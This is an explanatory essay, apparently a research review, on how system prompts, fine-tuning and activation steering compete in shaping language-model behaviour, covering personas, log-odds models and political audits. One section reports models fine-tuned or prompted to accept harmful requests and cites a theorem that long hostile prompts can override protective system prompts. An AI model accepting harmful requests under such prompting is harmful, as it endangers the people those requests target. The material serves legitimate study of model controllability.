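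Yet the instruction seldom removed the effect of training completely. When both models had the same prompt, the trained one still leaned further in its trained direction than the other in 59 of the 66 cases, including 28 of the 35 reversals. About half of those differences were smaller than five points. Liu and colleagues did not test the retention rate for significance or repeat the training to see how much the rate varies by chance, so some of the smallest differences may be noise.

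### A questionnaire that prompts control almost completely

Before these tasks, Liu and colleagues checked their training with a 46-item questionnaire that asks fairly directly about Thinking and Feeling. Here the prompts moved answers much further than training did. The figures are percentages of Feeling answers:

| Condition | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.0 | 39.1 | 47.8 |
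| Trained towards Feeling | 82.6 | 54.3 | 56.5 |
| Original with Feeling prompt | 93.5 | 87.0 | 95.7 |
| Original with Thinking prompt | 8.7 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| Trained towards Feeling, with Thinking prompt | 10.9 | 13.0 | 2.2 |

Each question is worth 2.2 points, so after the Thinking prompt, Feeling training still shifted the score by the equivalent of one question on the first model, three on the second and none on the third. Anyone who had tested only with the questionnaire would have concluded that instructions erase this kind of training.

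The most likely reason for the difference is that the prompt and the questionnaire are about the same thing. An instruction to "use logic" almost determines the answer to a question about logic and feelings, but not which gambling machine to play. The model has to work out how the instruction applies to that choice, which leaves more room for its trained habits to affect the result. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it doesn't fit every case. With the Thinking prompt, the original Llama 3.2 3B chose the faster route every time, so the instruction was evidently clear enough, but the Feeling variant mostly did not follow it.

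The training was also light. It used LoRA on one set of preference pairs and stopped when the training loss levelled off. All the training for the project, including pilot runs and failed attempts, took about 98 GPU-hours, a tiny fraction of the time used for DeepSeek's R1. The prompt was two sentences long and had no worked examples. SPACE therefore compares a small amount of training with a small amount of instruction, and neither the 12-point residue nor the 35-point shift is an upper limit on the effect of training or prompting.

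Training did less damage to general ability than the personality prompts did. On three tests of science, reading comprehension and arithmetic, 22 of 24 changes in accuracy after training were smaller than 1.2 points. The prompts lowered accuracy on the science questions in all six conditions, by up to 5.65 points. In AxBench, by contrast, LoRA reduced relevance more than a good prompt did, though the two studies measured different kinds of damage.

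### Harmful requests, with training and prompts in every combination

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, report a simpler test with more at stake, as the starting point for a study of how far trained habits spread beyond the prompt they were trained under. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to accept harmful requests, using no system prompt in the training. They then tested the original and the fine-tuned model with no system prompt, with a safety prompt that told the model to refuse harmful requests, and with a malicious prompt that told it to accept them. These are the percentages of harmful requests that each model accepted:

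| System prompt | Original model | Fine-tuned to accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| Safety | 0 | 26.2 |
| Malicious | 76.1 | 100 |

Each column contains one conflict between training and a prompt. In the right-hand column, the safety prompt lowered the fine-tuned model's acceptance of requests by 73.8 points, to 26.2%, which is a very large effect for a paragraph of text. The original model accepted none with the same prompt, so the remaining 26.2% is due to the fine-tuning.

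In the left-hand column, the trained habit is the refusal that the model's maker trained into it. The malicious prompt broke this habit for 76.1% of requests. By either measure, the instruction changed about three quarters of the trained behaviour. The two figures may well be close by coincidence, since the fine-tuning and the original safety training were very different in scale.

Zhao and colleagues take the results to mean that a model's default tendencies still influence it when instructions oppose them. That is a reasonable reading, but the evidence comes from one model and one prompt in each direction. The test also lacks a neutral system prompt for comparison. The fine-tuning conversations had no system prompt, so adding any system prompt makes the conversation less like the training examples. Part of the fall from 100% to 26.2% might therefore have happened with an unrelated prompt,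 in which case the safety instruction itself had less effect than it appears.

### Attempts to break character

SPACE and the harmful-request test leave out steering. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) compared prompts, fine-tuning and activation steering as ways of giving a model a personality, then told the model to drop that personality.

They worked with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, and with eleven personas, among them sarcastic, poetic, remorseful, loving and malicious. Each persona had a "constitution" of about ten statements in the first person. Training had two stages:

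1. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered many questions with the constitution in its system prompt. The model being trained answered the same questions without it. DPO then taught the smaller model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own.
2. The model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Supervised fine-tuning on these texts followed.

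The first stage in effect trains the model to behave as it would with a system prompt, without including the prompt in the training data. The training was heavier than in SPACE. The two stages used about 6 million and 8 million tokens for each persona, and the DPO setting that keeps a model close to its starting point was ten times weaker.

For the prompted version, Maiya and colleagues put the same constitution in the original model's system prompt. For the steered version, they derived a vector from the difference between replies with and without that prompt and added it across the middle three quarters of the layers. They tuned the coefficients by hand to 0.7 for Llama, 4 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma.

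Each version then answered 500 questions with an instruction to break character added at the end. There were eight such instructions, including "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." A small classifier, trained on replies given without these instructions, guessed which of the eleven personas had produced each reply. Its F1 score measures how recognisable the persona still is. The score combines the share of a persona's replies that the classifier identifies with the share of its guesses that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

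The prompted personas were the least robust, and the models often went back to sounding like a standard assistant. Steering was much more robust on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. Training scored highest on average across the three models, and using both training stages worked better than using only the first.

Prompting and training are fairly close at producing a personality when nothing opposes it, so this ranking does not come from training being much better at that task. *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation* (Handa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in this unopposed setting, using worked examples in the prompt and LoRA to induce five personality traits. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gain in the trait was 0.69 for prompting and 0.74 for LoRA on Gemma-2-2B, and 0.65 and 0.75 on Llama-3-8B. Most of the difference came from agreeableness, where prompting was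 weak. Steering gained 0.39 on Gemma, the only model for which the paper reports steering results.

However, at least four of the eight instructions in the test by Maiya and colleagues tell the model to behave as it normally would, in words such as "Only respond in a way that feels most like you." A model with a sarcastic system prompt has to drop the sarcasm to obey, but a model trained to be sarcastic arguably obeys by staying sarcastic, because that is its normal behaviour. Only three of the eight clearly ask for something that conflicts with the trained character, such as a neutral tone or the style of a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant". The average over all eight is therefore good evidence that training changes the default behaviour, which is what Maiya and colleagues set out to show, but weaker evidence that a trained character withstands an instruction to abandon it. Separate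 scores for the three conflicting instructions would be much more informative.

A second test used an out-of-character reply as the opposition. The original model answered a question in its usual manner, the user wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model continued. These are the classifier's F1 scores for the continuation:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
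| First stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The earlier reply in the context pulled the model back towards the standard assistant, and more training reduced this effect. Maiya and colleagues did not run this test on prompted or steered models. Earlier post-training can also make a new character harder to train in. Qwen's lower scores fit a remark by Lambert, a co-author of the paper, in his newsletter Interconnects that Qwen models have more rigid personalities that are harder to train away.

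The trained models also wrote more coherently in character, according to a judge model that compared pairs of replies. They beat the steered models in 78% to 94% of comparisons, and the prompted models in 89% on Llama, 93% on Qwen and only 57% on Gemma. The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which had also written the training examples for the first stage, so it may have favoured replies that resembled its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as evaluators may introduce bias and circularity.

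The trained character may weaken outside chat. The LessWrong post *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* reproduced the results, then applied the same classifier to emails that the trained models wrote while working as agents. The F1 score fell by about 0.4 to 0.6, to between 0.29 and 0.55, although nobody had told the models to break character. The classifier was trained on chat replies, so it may just be bad at recognising sarcasm in a business email. But if the drop reflects a real change in the models' behaviour, a change of task can suppress a trained character that had survived direct instructions to drop it.

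### Size of shift and residue

*An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture accompanying Lambert's RLHF Book, lists prompting, steering and training "in order of increasing effect (and effort)" and describes prompting as working surprisingly well but not being stable. The experiments above suggest splitting "effect" into the size of the shift in behaviour and how much of that shift remains when another method pushes the opposite way.

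Prompts often change behaviour a great deal. They moved answers to the SPACE questionnaire further than training did on every model where Liu and colleagues tried both, and they changed about three quarters of the responses to harmful requests in both directions. The case for training is mainly that its effect can persist under an opposite instruction. Even where that instruction had the larger effect, the trained model usually remained somewhat different from an untrained model given the same instruction.

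The purpose determines whether the size of the shift or the amount of remaining behaviour matters more. A company that wants a less chatty assistant can be satisfied with a prompt that removes 70% of the chattiness. But if a company needs a model never to help with a dangerous request, a prompt that lowers acceptance from 100% to 26% has failed, even though the shift is large.

Training and prompting each had an effect that the other did not remove. In the gambling task, a model trained towards Feeling still changed its choices by 35 points when given the Thinking prompt. Training has the practical advantage that it affects every conversation, even when nobody has written a suitable prompt.

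The failure of these prompts to remove the trained preference also doesn't show that no prompt could, because all of them were short and nobody optimised them to defeat the training. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) offers evidence that a prompt's influence can be increased without changing its wording or the model's weights. The method calculates the model's scores for the next token twice, once with the desired system prompt and once with the default one, and multiplies the difference by an adjustable factor, which makes the tokens favoured by the desired prompt even more probable. This raised refusal rates on OffTopicEval, one of its three benchmarks, by up to 45 percentage points, which suggests that the ordinary prompt had left much of the default behaviour in place. The method requires access to the model's token scores, so customers who can only send text to a commercial model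 cannot use it. Nobody has yet applied it to the trained variants in SPACE, where it could show how much of the remaining preference is due to weak prompting.

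## Why training often outweighs instructions: a calculation in log-odds

A calculation in log-odds gives one reason why an instruction that opposes a model's training can change its answers a great deal and still leave some of the training's effect in place. The calculation assumes that the model's starting tendency, the text in its context and any steering each add to the log-odds, and that training mainly changes the starting tendency.

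### The same push from different starting points

If a model shows a behaviour with probability p, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). Probabilities of 1%, 50% and 99% give log-odds of −4.6, 0 and 4.6.

Suppose an instruction adds 3 to the log-odds of a behaviour. If the model starts at 50%, the probability rises to 95%. If training has pushed the model down to 1%, the same instruction raises it only to 17% (from −4.6 to −1.6 in log-odds). The instruction adds the same amount in both cases, but it looks much weaker when training has made the behaviour unlikely.

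One result from SPACE fits this calculation well. In the negotiation task, the Thinking prompt cut the original Qwen model's rate of quitting by 81 percentage points and the trained model's by only 16, but the log-odds of quitting fell by similar amounts, 4.9 and 4.1.

### A formula for examples and steering

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turn this idea into a formula. They start from Bayes' rule, by which the final log-odds are the starting log-odds plus the evidence. Their formula is

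log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + k·a

Here b is the starting value, N is the number of examples of the behaviour in the context, and a is the steering coefficient. The numbers γ and α set how fast the evidence from examples grows, and k is the effect of one unit of steering.

If every example counted equally, the middle term would be γN. But earlier work found that a model's loss on each new example falls as a power of the number it has already seen. Bigelow and colleagues therefore let example n add an amount proportional to 1/n^α. Over N examples, these amounts sum to roughly N^(1−α)/(1−α), which is where the exponent comes from. With α = 0.5, the evidence grows as the square root of N, so doubling it takes four times as many examples.

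For the steering term, we also assume that the model represents the behaviour as a direction in its activation space, and that the log-odds depend linearly on the activation's component along that direction. Adding a given vector along that direction then changes the log-odds by the same amount for every input.

Setting the total to zero gives the crossover point, the number of examples at which the behaviour becomes more likely than not:

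N* = [−(b + k·a)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

### The test on five personas

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula with five personas that models rarely adopt by default: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic and convinced that life has no meaning. For each persona, they used 1,000 questions asking whether a given statement is something the model would say. The answer that fit the persona was "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the other half, so a model that simply tended to agree would not appear to have the persona.

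They put between 0 and 128 questions in the context, each answered as the persona would, and steered at one layer with a range of coefficients. They averaged the results over 100 random sequences for each number of examples. They then fitted b, γ, α and k separately for each persona and model, leaving out some steering coefficients each time and predicting the results for those.

The probability of a matching answer rose along an S-shaped curve as examples accumulated. Positive steering reduced the number of examples needed to reach a given probability, and negative steering increased it. The correlation between predicted and observed crossover points was 0.97 for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B, and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

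The formula also worked outside these conditions. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the predicted and observed probabilities had a correlation of 0.98, although this model adopted the personas after only a few examples. The correlation was 0.96 when the examples taught a model to swap the labels in a sentiment task, and 0.87 for traits that models already tend to show.

These are good fits, but the predictions are easier than they may sound because the omitted coefficients lay between or beside coefficients in the fitting data, so the formula mostly had to interpolate. A high correlation also shows only that predicted and observed crossovers rise and fall together, and their values could still differ. Using the formula to predict the crossover for a new persona would require measuring its four parameters first.

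The experiment did not vary training or written instructions either. It measured the starting value b without explaining how training produces it.

### How training moves the starting value

The missing step comes from a standard result about reinforcement learning. Developers usually keep the model close to a reference model, which is typically the model after supervised fine-tuning, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. They do this by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

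average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref. β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given divergence.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the best possible policy for a fixed prompt. At the maximum, a small change to any reply's probability brings no gain, so for each reply y with reward r(y),

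r(y) − β(ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1) − λ = 0,

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The constant Z is the same for every reply, so it cancels when one reply's probability is divided by another's:

ln[π(y₁)/π(y₂)] = ln[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r₁ − r₂)/β

A reward gap of r therefore shifts the log-odds by r/β. The same holds for a whole behaviour if all replies that show it earn one reward and all other replies earn another. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) recommends interpreting this optimum as Bayes' rule. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) specifies that the reference model supplies the starting odds and exp(r/β) supplies the evidence. This has the same form as the formula for examples and steering, so we can include the effect of training in b.

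Because the reward gap is divided by β, training with a small β can turn a mild preference among raters into nearly consistent behaviour in the model. Suppose raters prefer blunt replies to flattering ones by 61% to 39%. By the reward-model formula given earlier, that is a reward gap of about 0.46. If β is 0.1, the gap shifts the log-odds by 4.6, so a model that flattered in half its replies before training would do so in 1% afterwards. If β is 1, it would still flatter in 39%.

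Real training only approximates the optimum that this result describes. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the model stays near the reference when β is very large. When β approaches zero, the model concentrates on the highest-scoring replies among those the reference could already produce. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) also allows β to be exactly zero, which means maximising reward with no penalty. Then r/β has no finite value, and only the limits of training stop the shift from growing.

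### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose training has left a model with odds of 1 to 99 of showing some behaviour, so b = −4.6. Let γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and let each unit of steering add 1.5 to the log-odds. Without steering, the crossover comes when the square root of N reaches 4.6. This happens when N is just over 21, so it takes 22 examples.

| Starting odds | Steering coefficient | Log-odds still to make up | Examples needed |
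|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 99 | 0 | 4.60 | 22 |
| 1 to 99 | 1 | 3.10 | 10 |
| 1 to 99 | 2 | 1.60 | 3 |
| 1 to 9,999 | 0 | 9.21 | 85 |
| 1 to 9,999 | 1 | 7.71 | 60 |

The first few examples seem to have little effect. Five raise the probability from 1% to 9%, ten raise it to 19%, and 40 raise it to 85%. Someone who stopped after five would conclude that prompting could not change the habit.

When training shifts the log-odds twice as far, as in the fourth row, overturning the habit takes about four times as many examples. If α is above zero, the number of examples needed grows faster than the shift, and how much faster depends heavily on α. At an α of 0.3, nine examples would overturn the first habit.

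### Training also changes how much a prompt counts

The calculation so far has treated training as changing only b. But training a model to follow instructions, including training it on an instruction hierarchy, also raises γ, which is how strongly the model follows its context.

The two effects can offset each other. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 9 and γ = 1, so that five examples are enough to reach the crossover. Training then lowers the odds to 1 to 99 but also doubles γ. The model now shows the behaviour far less often by default, but six examples are still enough to reach the crossover.

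In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) found preliminary signs that reinforcement learning from human feedback made undesired behaviour in Meta's LLaMA models easier to tell apart from the models' other behaviour. In their framework, this means each bad sentence in a prompt carries more evidence of that behaviour. They left a proper investigation for later work.

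The derivation for training has the same gap, because it finds the best policy for a fixed prompt. If training never included an instruction to flatter, the derivation does not determine what the model will do when it receives one. We can conclude that the trained habit resists the instruction only if we also assume that the shift of r/β carries over to prompts containing that instruction. If training instead rewards blunt replies by default and flattering replies on request, the reward difference changes sign when the prompt asks for flattery, and the same procedure teaches both the habit and obedience to the instruction that overrides it.

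Training can produce a habit that is hard to prompt away, but this does not follow from the mathematics alone. The outcome depends on whether the training data rewarded the habit even when an instruction opposed it.

### Where the effects do not add

The figures already given contradict the assumption that effects add. In the corrigibility test by Panickssery and colleagues, the opposing prompt lowered the log-odds by 0.16 on its own but by 1.22 when steering was also in place. In SPACE's gambling task, the Thinking prompt moved the log-odds by 0.24 in the original model and by 1.46 in the model trained towards Feeling. If effects simply added, each prompt would have moved the log-odds by the same amount in both conditions.

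Part of the mismatch may come from averaging, because a mean probability over many questions can hide questions whose probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and barely move. But in both cases the prompt had more effect when something else had pushed the model away from the prompted behaviour. An instruction would have this effect if it set a level rather than simply pushing in one direction, because it would change a model near that level only a little and a model far from it a lot.

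For Llama 3.1 8B, the formula held for steering coefficients between −3 and 3 on three of the personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two. When steering was strong enough, answers drifted towards 50%, even when many examples pointed clearly to the persona. Bigelow and colleagues found no clear effect of steering on another small model, phi-4-mini.

A prompt can also do things that adding a fixed vector cannot. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave models the same inputs with two different prompts. For example, a model read 1,920 short stories, once with a question about their topic and once with a question about the emotion they expressed. They then looked for the simplest transformation that would turn the activations under the first prompt into those under the second. To test each transformation, they ran the model with the first prompt,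 replaced one layer's activation with the transformed version, and checked whether the model behaved as if it had been given the second prompt.

Ordinary steering, which applies a constant shift, made the model behave more as it does under the second prompt, and so did adding a rotation and a change of scale. But only a more general linear map, which can mix dimensions and stretch them unequally, came close to grouping the inputs as the second prompt does. A constant shift moves every story by the same amount, so it cannot group the joyful stories together and separate them from the sad ones.

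The formula by Bigelow and colleagues suits a choice between showing a persona and not showing it. An instruction to classify stories by emotion should raise the probability of different answers for different stories, and many useful system prompts are more like this instruction than like a persona.

### Turning up the system prompt

If a trained habit wins because the instruction supplies too little evidence, multiplying that evidence should help. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* does this with the method described earlier. Its formula, with z for a token's score under each system prompt and s for the adjustable "system prompt strength", is

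score = z_system + s(z_system − z_default)

The factor is called α in the paper and s here, to avoid confusion with the exponent above. The difference between two tokens' scores is the log-odds of one against the other. The formula can also be written as z_default + (1 + s)(z_system − z_default), so s = 1 doubles what the desired prompt contributes beyond the default one. In the opening example, doubling the instruction's contribution from 3 to 6 would raise the behaviour from 17% to 80%.

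The tests used five open models. One told the model to act as a specialist, such as a medical assistant, and to refuse questions outside its field. Another told it to answer school mathematics problems as a weak student would, so lower accuracy meant better compliance. A third checked formatting and similar constraints with a script. Here are the results at s = 0, which is ordinary prompting, and at s = 1, in percent:

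| Model | Off-topic questions refused | On-topic questions accepted | Accuracy as a weak student | Constraints followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 65.5 → 76.2 | 53.3 → 36.5 | 88.0 → 46.5 | 63.8 → 65.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 33.1 → 46.5 | 88.8 → 83.8 | 91.0 → 31.5 | 66.9 → 68.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 51.9 → 61.3 | 90.4 → 79.9 | 94.5 → 44.5 | 68.3 → 70.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9 → 60.6 | 98.9 → 72.5 | 43.0 → 12.5 | 71.8 → 80.3 |
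| Olmo-3.1-32B | 50.3 → 75.5 | 80.3 → 66.0 | 19.0 → 13.0 | 78.9 → 81.5 |

Qwen-2.5-14B still got 91% of the problems right when an ordinary prompt told it to play a weak student. At s = 2 its accuracy fell to 11%. The prompt was already moving the token scores in the right direction, but not far enough to change the answers.

The refusal results are less impressive because every model also accepted fewer questions within its field. The paper's text calls that acceptance stable, which contradicts its table. The text also reports an average gain of 5.2 points on the constraints, but the five gains in the table average 3.1.

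The gain of 45 percentage points in refusals mentioned earlier came from a variant of the method that replaced the neutral default with a prompt describing the unwanted behaviour, an overly helpful assistant that answers everything. At s = 3, Llama refused 62.8% of off-topic questions and still accepted 96% of on-topic ones. However, it refused under 5% of off-topic questions written to trick it. With this variant, Qwen-2.5-7B refused fewer plain off-topic questions than it did with ordinary prompting.

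The best value of s was usually between 0.5 and 1 for formatting, and between 1 and 2 for behaviour that opposes a model's training as a helpful assistant. The log-odds account predicts this, because a stronger habit needs more evidence to overturn it. But high values also harmed general performance. When Llama was told to answer as a strong student, its accuracy fell from 83.5% at s = 0 to 65.5% at s = 2. The method also takes about twice the computation of ordinary prompting.

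### The same text as a prompt and as a vector

If prompts and steering both change one underlying quantity, a large enough steering coefficient should reproduce a prompt's effect on everything that depends on that quantity. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check this. It derives a steering vector from each of several texts about taking or avoiding risks, and also uses the same text as a system prompt.

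Some of the texts were commands for a particular task, such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible". Others stated an intention to follow a risky or cautious strategy in that task, described a risk-taking person, or listed broad personality traits without mentioning risk. In both behavioural tests, a card game and a balloon game, the player can try for more reward at the risk of losing it. Two questionnaires measured how the models described themselves. The four models had 7 to 8 billion parameters each.

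Kocielnik and colleagues measured the coefficient in units of the normal variation of activations along the vector. At a coefficient of 1, the prompt moved the log-odds more than the vector did, by a median factor of 11. They then raised the coefficient as far as 8. The table gives the vector's effect as a multiple of the prompt's, so 1 means that they were equal:

| Text | Behaviour, coefficient 1 | Behaviour, coefficient 8 | Questionnaires, coefficient 1 | Questionnaires, coefficient 8 |
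|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command for the card game | 0.23 | 1.64 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Command for the balloon game | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| Intention for the card game | 0.28 | 3.32 | 0.81 | 5.94 |
| Intention for the balloon game | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 8.20 |
| Description of a thrill-seeker | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

Some rows support the idea that steering adds log-odds in proportion to its coefficient. For the card-game command, the vector's effect on behaviour roughly doubled each time the coefficient doubled. The thrill-seeker vector's effects instead levelled off far below the prompt's.

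The results fit poorly with the idea of one underlying quantity. If the balloon-game intention changed a single level of risk-taking, the vector would be equally strong relative to the prompt on every measure. At a coefficient of 8, the vector had about a third of the prompt's effect on behaviour but eight times the prompt's effect on the questionnaires. So even with the text held constant, no single conversion factor turns a coefficient into an equivalent prompt. The balloon-game figures need some caution, because the models put only about 4% of their probability on valid answers and the researchers had to rescale that share.

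With other vectors, the effects on behaviour and on questionnaire answers differed even more. Kocielnik and colleagues built some vectors from the model's own risky and cautious choices, without any descriptive text. These changed behaviour more than random vectors did in all 16 combinations of method, model and game, but had little effect on questionnaire answers. Vectors built from descriptions of personality or risk-taking had a larger effect than random vectors on questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations, and on behaviour in none of 40.

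This matters for the correlation of 0.97 because, in their persona tests, Bigelow and colleagues also asked models what they would say about themselves. Their formula describes how examples and steering change those answers. It is not known whether it would predict choices in a task equally well, and the risk-taking results suggest that at least the starting value and the effect of steering would differ for choices.

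### Two theoretical results from 2023

Two theoretical results from 2023 seemed to conflict on how much a prompt can do. In the first, Wolf and colleagues describe a model's output as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part, which has weight w. Their main theorem is that, for any w above zero, some prompt makes the model behave almost as badly as the ill-behaved part alone.

The proof assumes that the two parts are distinguishable, meaning that a sentence typical of the ill-behaved part raises that part's log-odds by at least a fixed amount d on average, however many sentences came before. If each sentence in a prompt adds about d, it takes roughly ln((1 − w)/w)/d sentences to overcome the starting log-odds. With w = 1% and d = 0.5, that is about nine sentences. If training cuts w to 0.01%, it is about 18.

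Wolf and colleagues also show that a long enough hostile prompt can outweigh a protective system prompt. The result requires a further assumption, which limits how much the evidence varies from one sequence of sentences to another. In their analysis, evidence grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, while in the formula by Bigelow and colleagues it grows more slowly. Both allow it to grow without limit, so enough text overturns any habit of finite strength. But real context windows are finite and the theorem concerns a prompt built for the purpose, so a deployer's two-sentence instruction may fall far short of the evidence needed.

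The second result, from *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* by Petrov, Torr and Bibi, is that a prompt cannot change the relative attention a layer gives to the tokens of the user's text. Attention gives token i a weight proportional to exp(sᵢ), where sᵢ is a relevance score. The ratio of two tokens' weights is therefore exp(s₁ − s₂), and adding a prompt does not alter it. Suppose a layer divides its attention 60 to 40 between two tokens. If a prompt takes half of the attention, the tokens receive 30 and 20, which is still 3 to 2. The prompt can add its own contribution to the output, but it cannot make the layer attend more to the second token than to the first. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the parameters that produce the scores.

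This argument covers one attention layer and assumes that the weights and the activations of the user's text are fixed. In a full model, earlier layers mix the prompt into those activations, so the scores in later layers can change. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves a related limit, also for a single layer with fixed weights, on prompts made of freely trained vectors, which are more flexible than words. It constructs a set of examples, all sharing a token, that no such prompt can make the model reproduce.

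The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. Wolf and colleagues ask whether a prompt can bring out behaviour that the model already has some probability of producing, and Petrov and colleagues ask whether a prompt can create a computation that the weights do not support. The first question applies to trained habits such as flattery or excessive length, since the model can still produce blunt or short replies. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayes' rule to draw a similar distinction. It treats a prompt as evidence about which training task the model now faces, and derives the conditions under which the best possible prompt suffices for a new task and those under which the weights must be changed.

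## Political answers: how far a system prompt can move them

Language models learn from text written across the political spectrum, so a prompt should be able to bring out most political opinions. Two audits from 2026 reached seemingly conflicting results about how much prompts matter. In one, the prompt explained about 90% of the variation in the models' answers, and the choice of model explained under 3%. In the other, the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation on nearly every scale, and the prompt explained 2% or less.

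### Twelve personas and ten lead-ins

Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, tested seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. They wrote 12 personas as system prompts of 70 to 250 words, with phrases such as "You believe...". The personas were economically left-wing, economically right-wing, socially libertarian or socially authoritarian, each in three strengths from moderate to radical. Every model answered 70 questions with each persona and without any, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers repeated this ten times, collecting 63,700 answers in total.

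The personas moved the answers a long way from each model's own baseline. On a plane with an economic and a social scale, each from 0 to 100, the average distance ranged from 24 points for DeepSeek to 33 for Kimi K2. The four radical personas moved DeepSeek's answers by 38 points on average, while a politically neutral persona of the same length moved them by 4, so prompt length did not cause the shift, at least for DeepSeek.

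Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave three political questionnaires to 26 models, ten times each with an identical prompt. They varied the wording for only seven models, slightly changing the lead-in but not the questions themselves, for example from "What is your opinion on the following proposition" to "What is your view on the following proposition". On the five scales in their main results, differences between models accounted for 90% to 98% of the variation, and differences between lead-ins for 0.4% to 1.7%. A fuller table shows one exception, a scale for attitudes to authority, where differences between models accounted for only 73%.

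### The variance calculation

An invented example shows how both results can be right. Two models answer a questionnaire scored from 0 (right) to 100 (left), with two lead-ins and then with two personas:

| Model | Lead-in 1 | Lead-in 2 | Left-wing persona | Right-wing persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 69 | 95 | 15 |
| B | 61 | 59 | 85 | 5 |

The four lead-in scores have a mean of 65. They differ from it by 6, 4, −4 and −6, and the squares of these differences add up to 104, which is the total variation. Replacing each score with its model's mean, 70 for A and 60 for B, puts every value 5 away from 65, so the model's part is 4 × 5² = 100. The means for the two lead-ins are 66 and 64, each 1 away from 65, so the prompt's part is 4 × 1² = 4. The model therefore explains 100/104, or 96%, of the variation, and the prompt explains 4%.

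With the personas, the overall mean is 50 and the models' means are 55 and 45, so the model's part is again 100. But the personas' means are 90 and 10, each 40 away from 50, so the prompt's part is 4 × 40² = 6,400. The model now explains 100/6,500, or 1.5%, of the variation, and the prompt explains 98.5%. Model A is still exactly ten points to the left of model B with every prompt, and the model's share fell only because the personas added so much other variation.

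Models can also respond differently to the same persona. Suppose that B scored 75 and 15 with the two personas. The model's part would still be 100 and the prompt's part would be 4,900, but the total would be 5,100. The remaining 100 is called the interaction. In the audit by Bućan and colleagues, the interaction was larger than the fixed differences between models:

| Source of variation | Economic scale | Social scale |
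|---|---|---|
| Persona | 88.2% | 93.1% |
| Model | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| Interaction | 8.4% | 5.1% |

Bućan and colleagues explain the conflict with the other audit in the same way. They concede that the personas' large share is "partly by construction" because they chose personas from across the political range. Their figures still rule out a model that ignored the personas, since such a model would have produced a much larger interaction.

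The shares of variation also depend on which models are tested. On the economic scale of the Political Compass, a questionnaire scored from −10 (left) to 10 (right), six of the seven models in the wording test by Sakhawat and colleagues averaged between −6.3 and −2.5, while Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 3.0. But even without Grok, the published means and standard deviations imply that the model explains about 97% of the variation.

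Most changes a deployer might make to a prompt are bigger than a new lead-in and smaller than a radical persona. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format each added significant variation to economic scores for most models. A percentage of variance from either audit cannot predict the effect of such a change, because it depends on which other prompts and models were tested, so the shift in points is more useful.

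### Limits to what the personas could do

A larger shift doesn't necessarily mean better compliance. The radical right-wing persona moved the models by 52 points on average and the radical left-wing one by 38, but six of the seven models started on the economic left, so they had further to move to reach the right-wing target. On the economic scale, the models ended closer to the target with the left-wing persona than with the right-wing one.

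Stronger wording sometimes worked less well. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers with the radical left-wing persona than with the next strongest one. Bućan and colleagues also tested four personas that combined positions on both scales, such as left-wing economics with traditional social values. The positions each model reached enclosed only 11% to 33% of the plane formed by the two scales. Four personas are too few to show every position a model could take, and the questionnaire may tie the two scales together. But if no prompt can produce a particular combination of views, a deployer would need fine-tuning or steering to get it.

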